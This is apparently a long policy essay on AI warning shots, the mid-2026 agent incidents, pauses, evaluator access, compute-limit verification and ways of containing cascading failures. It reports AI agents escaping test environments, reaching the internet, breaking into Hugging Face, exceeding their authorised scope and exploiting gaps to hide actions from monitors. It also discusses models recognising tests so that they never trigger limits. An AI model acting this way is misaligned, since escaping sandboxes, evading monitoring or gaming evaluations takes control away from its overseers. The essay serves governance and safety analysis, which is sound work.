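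An AI disaster might be harder to learn from than a nuclear accident. Suppose an AI system running a city's water supply lets contaminated water through to meet a target for saving electricity. The first reports blame a broken valve, and the next day an official suspects foreign hackers. The company that sold the software says the city set it up wrongly. By the time investigators establish that the AI had detected the contamination, most people have stopped following the story, and those who still care disagree about whether the problem was the AI, the target or the privatisation of the waterworks.

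Even a disaster that everyone blames on AI might lead to more AI development. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could then argue that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. Companies could make the same argument after a cyberattack, because the abilities that help an attacker break into a system also help a defender find its weak points.

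Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a survivable disaster would almost certainly come from a weaker AI, because a system far more capable than people would not act clumsily and leave its opponents time to recover. Politicians might respond to such a warning by fixing the problem with the weaker system and letting work on more capable ones continue. Harm also need not grow in proportion to ability, so there may be no moderate disaster between today's incidents and a fatal one.

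Yudkowsky and Soares support their pessimism with the response to COVID-19. Experts still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote possibility should have persuaded governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses. By August 2025, such research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world. They also mention the US invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government, and the shock gave them the opportunity. An AI disaster might likewise help people who already have a plan to carry it out, even if the plan has little to do with the cause of the disaster.

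The most basic objection is that people have to interpret an event before it can warn them. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the writer Gwern on Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that alarmed users in 2023. Gwern wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that where one person sees a warning, another sees a minor bug that is easy to fix. As the calculation above shows, reasonable people can disagree like this in good faith if they start from different probabilities.

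People who are more hopeful about warning shots can reply that AI development now offers many chances for smaller failures. Companies replace their models every few months, and the models are far better at some tasks than at others. A system that expects its developers to retrain it soon might act before it is ready, or misjudge what it can do. Such failures could persuade people gradually, without a single dramatic disaster. They could also make people so used to AI agents breaking rules that new cases get little attention.

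### What followed the incidents of 2026

The incidents of mid-2026 are a useful test case for this dispute because nobody seriously doubted that AI agents had caused them. The table shows the main responses and their status in early December.

| Response | Status in early December 2026 | New legal duty? | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Both over | No | Direct |
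| Anthropic's pause of some training and tests | Announced as lasting several weeks | No | Probably direct |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the October release | No | Indirect, after poor results in internal tests |
| White House accord | Companies due to hire auditors by 31 December | No | Strong but partial |
| Super Intelligence Force | Report due in early 2027 | No, but it may recommend one | Partial |
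| Investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Companies under investigation | No, it applies existing law | Weak as a cause, stronger for its later course |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September | No | Uncertain |

The companies acted first. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The report came four weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

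On 20 September, 23 days after that run restarted, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models within days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The company reacted much faster than in the summer, which suggests it had learned something from July, but the second escape shows that the first pause had not solved the problem.

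A short pause can be enough if the repair takes only eleven days. OpenAI used the pause to cut its training environments off from the internet, and they stayed cut off after it ended. But outsiders could not confirm that the repair was complete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, The Straits Times reports.

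On 31 August, a month after disclosing its own models' break-ins, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' computer-security skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a launch is a bigger sacrifice than a brief pause, so it is stronger evidence that a company took the danger seriously. OpenAI might have made the same decision on the test results alone, but the incidents probably made it less willing to take the risk.

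The US government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six technology companies signed on 29 September, 78 days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that ensures problems get fixed. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the president called it "morally binding".

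On 3 December, the six companies agreed with officials to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The December deadline is 171 days after the attack. The companies will only "aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January.

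The accord's wording suggests that the incidents influenced it, because the companies promise to keep their models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. But the accord also covers biological and chemical threats, and the government was moving in this direction before July. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for examining the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm considers the accord a step towards lighter regulation, at a time when more people were calling for stricter rules. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the decision to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

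A binding rule could still come from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that the president announced on 4 October. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks, and its charter reportedly covers whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the source for these details, also quotes Democrats who doubt that a task force can replace enforceable safeguards.

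Officials also opened inquiries. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had begun one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and in October the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI. The FTC, which enforces consumer-protection law, is investigating several AI companies. Baker Botts treats the FTC investigation as part of the growing pressure after the summer's breaches, but Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The incident therefore can't have caused the investigation, though it may have widened it.

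The United States and China announced on 25 and 26 September that they would set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans write "SI" where the Chinese write "AI". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up. He also expected them to compare methods for testing models before release. The September meeting had not made the US president keener on regulation. He said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

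The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. So the US government was able to adopt binding AI rules that autumn, but they concerned trade and rivalry with China rather than escaped agents.

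The Soviet Union did not tell Sweden about the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, though it could have done so by telephone. A later convention obliges countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. The US–China channel has a similar purpose, but no published treaty obliges either government to use it.

The pessimists were largely right about the lasting effects. Within five months, the incidents had led to two short pauses at OpenAI, a delayed product, better-isolated training environments and a set of promises, but none of the new measures was legally binding on companies. The laws in California and New York that require companies to report incidents date from 2025. People who believe in warning shots can fairly answer that these incidents were a weak test of their view, because the agents killed nobody and few people outside the industry noticed any damage. They can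 also point out that competing companies and governments responded within months to events that did far less harm than Chernobyl.

### Deciding before the alarm goes off

To avoid disagreeing about what an event means, people could settle the question before it happens. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests describing a demonstration of dangerous AI to politicians or military leaders in advance and asking them to agree that something would have to be done if it succeeded. A firm commitment would be better, but even a loose agreement would make it more awkward to dismiss the event later. People might still find a reason why the real event differs from the one they agreed on, as they did when computers won at chess and Go.

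Agreed thresholds would also let officials match the response to the strength of the evidence. In the invented example with $10 billion of avoidable damage, one alarm justifies spending up to $1.5 billion, and two independent alarms justify up to $7.7 billion. A company could save its records, cut an agent's internet access and call in a second team after the first alarm, then halt all training after the second. Cheap first steps make false alarms less embarrassing, so staff have less reason to ignore the next one. If a failure can spread too far before the second alarm, the plan has to allow halting all training after the first.

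The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels are meant to help policymakers decide when to pause and intervene. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), the researchers who designed them say the important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. People can still correct course at level 3, but at level 4 they may start to lose that ability, and the system may be working against its safeguards. Governments would therefore have to make their most important decisions at level 3, when the evidence is easier to dispute.

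A threshold also needs a named person with the authority to act on it. If a company's security chief has to persuade the head of research, who then asks the chief executive on a Sunday, the decision could take longer than the 13 hours in which the July agents gained most of their access. The named person needs a deputy, and a promise that nobody will punish them for a reasonable false alarm. Without that promise, they will wait for better evidence than the plan requires.

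Governments can prepare the text of an agreement in the same way. Chatham House recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements on AI before a crisis, with their scope and function already fixed. It gives the example of a US-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The draft was ready years before countries agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016, so they could move relatively quickly once there was enough political support. Negotiators would still need that support for an AI agreement, but having a draft can save them months of work on basic questions.

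Rehearsals show which parts of a plan don't work. Before it resumed training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, the agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws. The exercise tested the barriers, but a company also has to rehearse what its managers would do after an escape.

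*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a war game in which players explore how competition over advanced AI might develop. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. The findings are the facilitators' impressions, and players don't risk their careers or their countries' security when they keep a promise. The game is therefore better for revealing missing plans than for predicting what real governments would do.

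Organisations can also ignore the results of a rehearsal. In an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which ran from January to August 2019, US officials practised their response to an imagined flu pandemic that began in China. They found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge and that states had trouble getting equipment. A draft report recorded these problems in October 2019. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared about two months later, and in the spring of 2020 American states were competing with one another for masks and ventilators.

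## Can limits set in advance prevent the transition?

A plan that waits for a warning can fail if the warning comes too late, people disagree about what it means, or it never comes. Some researchers and company heads therefore want to limit AI development before any sign of trouble.

Limits also make monitoring easier. Nobody can yet tell reliably whether a model has a hidden goal, or whether faster research is the start of an intelligence explosion. But an inspector may be able to tell whether a company has used more computing power than a rule allows, even without knowing whether the resulting model is dangerous. However, such a rule also holds back harmless models.

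### A halt, a slower pace, or a trigger

The strictest proposal is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on publishing research that makes AI more efficient and on keeping more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without supervision. They set the number so low because nobody knows how little computing power a dangerous AI would need. A 2025 open letter drew wider support, with over 50,000 signatures according to the AI Safety Newsletter. It asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

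Others want a way to slow AI development without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

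Amodei went further on 12 September, calling for a "slower pace" of development in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

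The most detailed plan for a slowdown is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, explained its four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments would buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion, make companies publish their AI research, and let other companies and countries catch up. They would also keep the progress reversible by destroying the data centres built since the deal if the deal broke down. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at AI that outperforms top human experts until people knew how to make more capable AI safe. The group gives this or something like it a 5–20% chance. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of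 total catastrophe.

The plan described in *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, considers a complete and permanent halt but predicts that it would collapse within years or decades. The longer the halt lasted, the more time a secret project would have to succeed.

A limit can also take effect only once a model reaches a certain score on a test of its abilities. Amodei proposed a law of this kind in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outside experts would have to test models for dangers in computer security, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed. The Decoder reports that he wants AI models to pass inspections before release, as aircraft do.

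The US government used its existing powers to do something similar in 2026. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found it had similar capabilities. Both companies had already trained their models when the restrictions applied.

A limit triggered by a test leaves harmless models alone, but it works only as well as the test does. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the exact conditions of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex. A model may also recognise the test and so never trigger the limit, which can't happen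 with a limit on computing power.

### What inspectors could check

Countries are unlikely to keep to a limit if they suspect that others are cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how inspectors could detect violations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that data centre owners describe their work truthfully, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six layers of verification that could establish both.

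| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Reveals the most about how owners use the chips | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers might tamper with the chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have checked record the data passing between chips | Could work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
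| Analog sensors | Inspectors repeat some of the declared work and compare the total with measurements such as power use | Could work with existing chips | Needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start soon | Staff may lie convincingly |
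| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | A country may be able to do it alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Inspectors can combine sensor readings with other checks. Suppose a company declares a training run and hands over a record of it. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the record at random, repeat the calculations on their own computers, and check that they get the same result. A match shows that the declared run was real, but not that it was the only one. If the declared work explains only 70% of the electricity the chips used, the company has to account for the rest.

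Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six. For now, though, a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors, because engineers have yet to build or test many of them. The layers that rely on people could begin operating with little preparation.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, despite their pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics. They found that inspectors could use existing hardware to verify some agreements, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. More than a year later, Chan and colleagues still listed verification tools among the things policymakers should prepare.

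Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Kokotajlo estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

Finding hidden data centres is a separate task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with satellite images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found inconsistencies. Satellites can thus reveal an undeclared building, but not what the chips inside are computing.

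Even perfect verification would show only that everyone was obeying the rule. Baker and colleagues stress that someone still has to work out whether the rule makes AI safer.

### Counting operations

The simplest rule limits the number of calculations, or operations, in a training run. The time a run takes is

time = total operations / (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

Suppose the limit on a run is 10²⁶ operations, and each chip delivers 4×10¹⁴ a second. Then 10,000 chips deliver 4×10¹⁸ a second and reach the limit after 2.5×10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days. Inspectors who visited the smaller site every three months would see the run in progress at least three times, but a whole run at the larger site could fit between two visits, so they would need continuous records there.

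Better algorithms weaken this rule because they lower the number of operations needed for a model of a given quality. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the number falls by two-thirds each year.

| Years after the rule starts | Operations needed for the same model | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3×10²⁵ | 10 days | 96 days | 2.6 years |
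| 2 | 1.1×10²⁵ | 3 days | 32 days | 322 days |
| 3 | 3.7×10²⁴ | 1 day | 11 days | 107 days |

After three years, a group with 1,000 chips could train a model in under four months that would have taken it almost eight years at the start. A company that stayed just below the limit could train a model that would have needed 27 times as many operations three years earlier. Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would have to measure progress in algorithms, which companies often keep secret. This is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into efficiency.

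Automated research creates a different problem because it can run on chips that companies have already installed. AI systems could run many small experiments and repeatedly improve an existing model without any training run exceeding the limit. One proposal that Kokotajlo supports would require companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research. That rule would cut Chan and colleagues' rough figure of 20 million AI researchers for OpenAI to 4 million, or to 400,000 if the figure is ten times too high. Experiments and training would use part of the 20%, but the AI researchers running on the rest could still far outnumber the company's human researchers.

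A rule against automated research would also be harder to check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could distinguish training a model from running one, by recording a data centre's computations and rerunning a random sample of them. But an AI doing research and a chatbot answering a customer are both running models, so inspectors would also have to find out what the outputs are used for. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that totals, such as the number of operations or the share used for training, are not enough to expose secret development.

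### A pause that makes a breakdown more dangerous

Plan A would prevent an intelligence explosion by restricting software while letting companies build more data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this would make breaking the deal more dangerous with each passing year. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

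The plan aims to make cheating pointless. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy its data centres. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country regularly sent them an encrypted message.

Forethought doubts that a country would notice a violation and act within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to act. Suppose China caught the United States cheating. If China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy the Chinese ones. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy. The United States might already have copied its new model elsewhere. China would therefore suffer an enormous and certain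 loss without necessarily catching up.

Forethought supports the basic idea of slowing down but would start by restricting chips and let software improve slowly, which leaves less unused computing power for anyone who breaks the deal. The drawback is that a large model that reasons in readable text may be easier to supervise than a smaller, more efficient one that doesn't. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but notes that governments could allow more chips later far more easily than they could destroy existing ones.

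### What happened to the pledge to pause

Companies could limit themselves without waiting for governments. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

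The usual explanation for such reversals is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A company falls behind if it pauses alone, and can gain by carrying on if its competitor pauses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk starting one alone.

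The new condition makes a pause least likely in a close race, when it might be most useful. If two companies are equally advanced and each will pause only with a significant lead, neither will pause, however dangerous their models become. A promise to pause if competitors do the same would avoid this, but each company would then need a way to check that the others had paused.

Anthropic now relies more on published reports about the risks of its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what the February report said about automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and vague questions, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research might speed up before AI did all of it. If Anthropic's limits had depended on this conclusion, they would have been based on weak evidence.

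### Evaluators inside the companies

After the summer's incidents, companies made the more modest promise to let outsiders see what they were doing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

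Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. The team received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team can publish without approval, though Anthropic may remove some information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work. METR was the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports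 that evaluators at the lowest level still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

The first result came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep back information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants to slow AI down, but outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement on the question they most need to check. METR did describe the important evidence it had to leave out.

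OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems where their assessments require it. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, while METR is studying a single large training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none is checking whether the company follows its own safety rules.

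Employees may also hesitate to speak to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

By early December, outsiders could see more of what the companies were doing, but they had no power to stop it. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Those inspectors work for an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can only publish a warning. Embedded evaluators shorten the detection and verification stages of the time budget but leave the decision to the company. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to admit auditors or supervisors, as US nuclear power stations must.

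### Delay, rivals and surveillance

One objection to limits is that they delay the benefits of AI. Kokotajlo replies that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. In Plan A, the economy still grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and by the middle of the decade only 8% of Americans have jobs. These figures are the plan's own, and most economists would find them astonishing. If progress were slow anyway, a limit on its pace would rarely apply, so it would cause little delay. Still, if limits do delay AI, people may die of diseases that faster AI might have cured.

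Another objection is that rivals won't comply. Kokotajlo answers that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, so a secret project with smuggled chips would fall behind. That depends on how fast total computing power grows. If it increased 100-fold, as Plan A allows by 2033, the 1% outside those data centres would equal all the AI computing power in the world at the start of the deal. No single project would have all of it, but a tenth might be enough if algorithms had also improved.

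Kokotajlo also argues that the United States could begin alone, because Chinese companies build largely on American progress and would slow down too. Forethought, by contrast, worries that if all research is public and China is allowed more chips under Plan A, China will be in a much stronger position should the deal collapse.

The most troubling objection is that enforcing a limit might require surveillance and concentrated power. Bostrom explored this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (useful) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and people could not put it back. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if anyone could have made them from metal, glass and an electric current.

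Bostrom argues that if such inventions exist, civilisation survives only if it can prevent almost everyone from misusing them and can solve problems that need worldwide cooperation. One measure he considers is having everybody wear cameras and microphones that AI monitors for signs of danger. He doesn't recommend building this system now, and he warns that a tyrant could use it to stay in power.

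People who favour limits on AI can answer that they need to monitor only data centres, because the most capable models require thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues deliberately exempt smaller users. They would also design the equipment to protect company secrets, and require several parties to agree before anyone could use it to shut down chips.

This answer weakens as algorithms improve. At the start of the worked example, eight chips would need about 990 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the number of operations needed kept falling by two-thirds every year, then after a little over six years eight chips could produce the same model within a year. The gains may not last that long, and a large model might not fit on eight chips. But if the gains did last and the model did fit, inspectors would have to look in private homes instead of data centres. Limits on chips may therefore give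 people only a certain number of years to make AI safe before enforcement resembles the surveillance Bostrom described.

Governments could also abuse the limits. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. ExoBrain reported that in February 2026 the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. This shows that a government can act against a single AI company, although these measures were not limits on AI development. The restrictions on new models later that year are more reassuring, because officials applied them to OpenAI as well once its model had similar capabilities.

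A law with published thresholds would make favouritism easier to detect, though a government could still choose thresholds that suited one company. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that a government convinced of the power of superintelligence might take over the AI companies. It would then be responsible for enforcing the limits on itself.

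## Can a failure be stopped while it is spreading?

If limits on AI development fail, or governments never agree on them, people can still try to keep a failure small once it has started. Foresters clear firebreaks so that a fire runs out of fuel, and engineers build similar barriers into computer networks, markets and power grids. Once in place, most of these barriers work without a new decision, which removes one of the slowest steps in responding.

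A factory can keep its machines on a separate network so that a virus in the office computers can't reach them. A hospital that buys from several suppliers won't lose all its equipment to one faulty product. A bank can limit how many payments an AI agent makes per hour, and an automatic halt can stop all payments if the total looks wrong. These measures work without anyone having to make a decision during the failure, unlike manual overrides, such as a valve that staff can close by hand.

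### How separation changes the spread

Suppose each failed system reaches 20 others and brings down 10% of them. The first failure then causes two more on average, those two cause four, and after ten rounds about 2,000 systems have failed. The average number of new failures that each failure causes is

*R* = *n* × *p*

where *n* is the number of systems it reaches and *p* is the chance that each of them fails. If *R* is below 1, each round is on average smaller than the one before, and the average total, including the first failure, is

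1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

If engineers separate the networks so that each failed system reaches only 8 others, *R* falls to 0.8 and an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 systems fail in total.

| Systems each failure reaches | *R* | Average total of failed systems |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | Grows until few systems are left |
| 12 | 1.2 | Grows until few systems are left |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 5 |
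| 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.25 |

The engineers can stop the growth without isolating every system, by cutting slightly more than half of the 20 connections. Of any further cuts, the first ones save the most systems. Going from 9 connections to 8 halves the average total number of failed systems, while going from 5 to 2 saves less than one system on average.

Using varied suppliers can achieve the same result by lowering *p*. If each failure still reaches 20 systems but brings down only 4% of them, *R* is again 0.8. A rate limit may leave *R* unchanged and only slow each round, but this gives people more time to act. With *R* at 2, about 1,000 systems fail within nine rounds, which takes nine minutes if a round lasts a minute and nine hours if it lasts an hour.

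How far a failure spreads depends heavily on chance, which the averages don't show. When each system is connected to 8 others, 43% of failures never spread, while a few take down dozens of systems. Even with 20 connections, about 18% of failures die out by themselves. A company that has seen one failure die out may therefore think its barriers worked when it was only lucky.

The calculation treats *p* as fixed, but an AI agent that is trying to spread can learn from blocked attempts. If it raises its chance of success from 10% to 15%, 8 connections give an *R* of 1.2 and the growth resumes. It can also attack the best-connected systems first, or stay quiet until people remove the barrier. Engineers can use past faults to estimate how often a random fault will cross a barrier, but those faults are little help in predicting how often an agent that looks for a new way through will succeed.

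### When every system has the same flaw

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update crashed each computer directly, without spreading from one to another. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimates that it had already affected about 8.5 million machines. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Many of the computers could not start up properly to receive a corrected update, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

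A staged release would have limited the damage, but separating the computers from one another would not have, because the fault came from a supplier they all shared. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company did not stage this type of update because it protects customers against new attacks, and they want that protection quickly.

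Using several suppliers makes failures smaller but more frequent. Imagine 1,000 hospitals that all use one security product, with a 1% chance each year of a disastrous update. An average of 10 hospitals fail per year, but in any given year either none fail or all 1,000 do. If ten suppliers with the same failure rate serve 100 hospitals each, the average is still 10. If the suppliers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group of hospitals fails rises to almost 10% a year, but there is practically no chance that all 1,000 fail together. The smaller failures are easier to cope with because patients can go to another hospital, which they can't do if every hospital has failed.

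AI is at least as uniform as security software. Many companies build their products on the same few models, and every copy of a model has the same weights. A hidden instruction that causes one copy to misuse its access will probably work on most of the others, so *p* could be close to 100% for all of them at once. Uniformity also helps with repairs, because a developer who finds the flaw can correct every copy it controls, but a faulty correction would spread just as widely.

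### What automatic halts have done in markets

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades and record prices by the fraction of a second, so we can see fairly well what a halt does. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the US stock and futures regulators. One firm had set a program to sell a large number of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program sold about 35,000 of them in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

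At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. IFM (2011) explains why such a short pause can help. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each of these sales can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. A pause interrupts this chain and gives buyers a chance to return.

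When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose, even though the program that had started the trouble kept selling until 2:51. The halt seems to have worked before anyone had found the cause. The regulators' slides, which the SEC (2010) published the same month, also date the start of the rebound to the pause, though the price might have turned then anyway.

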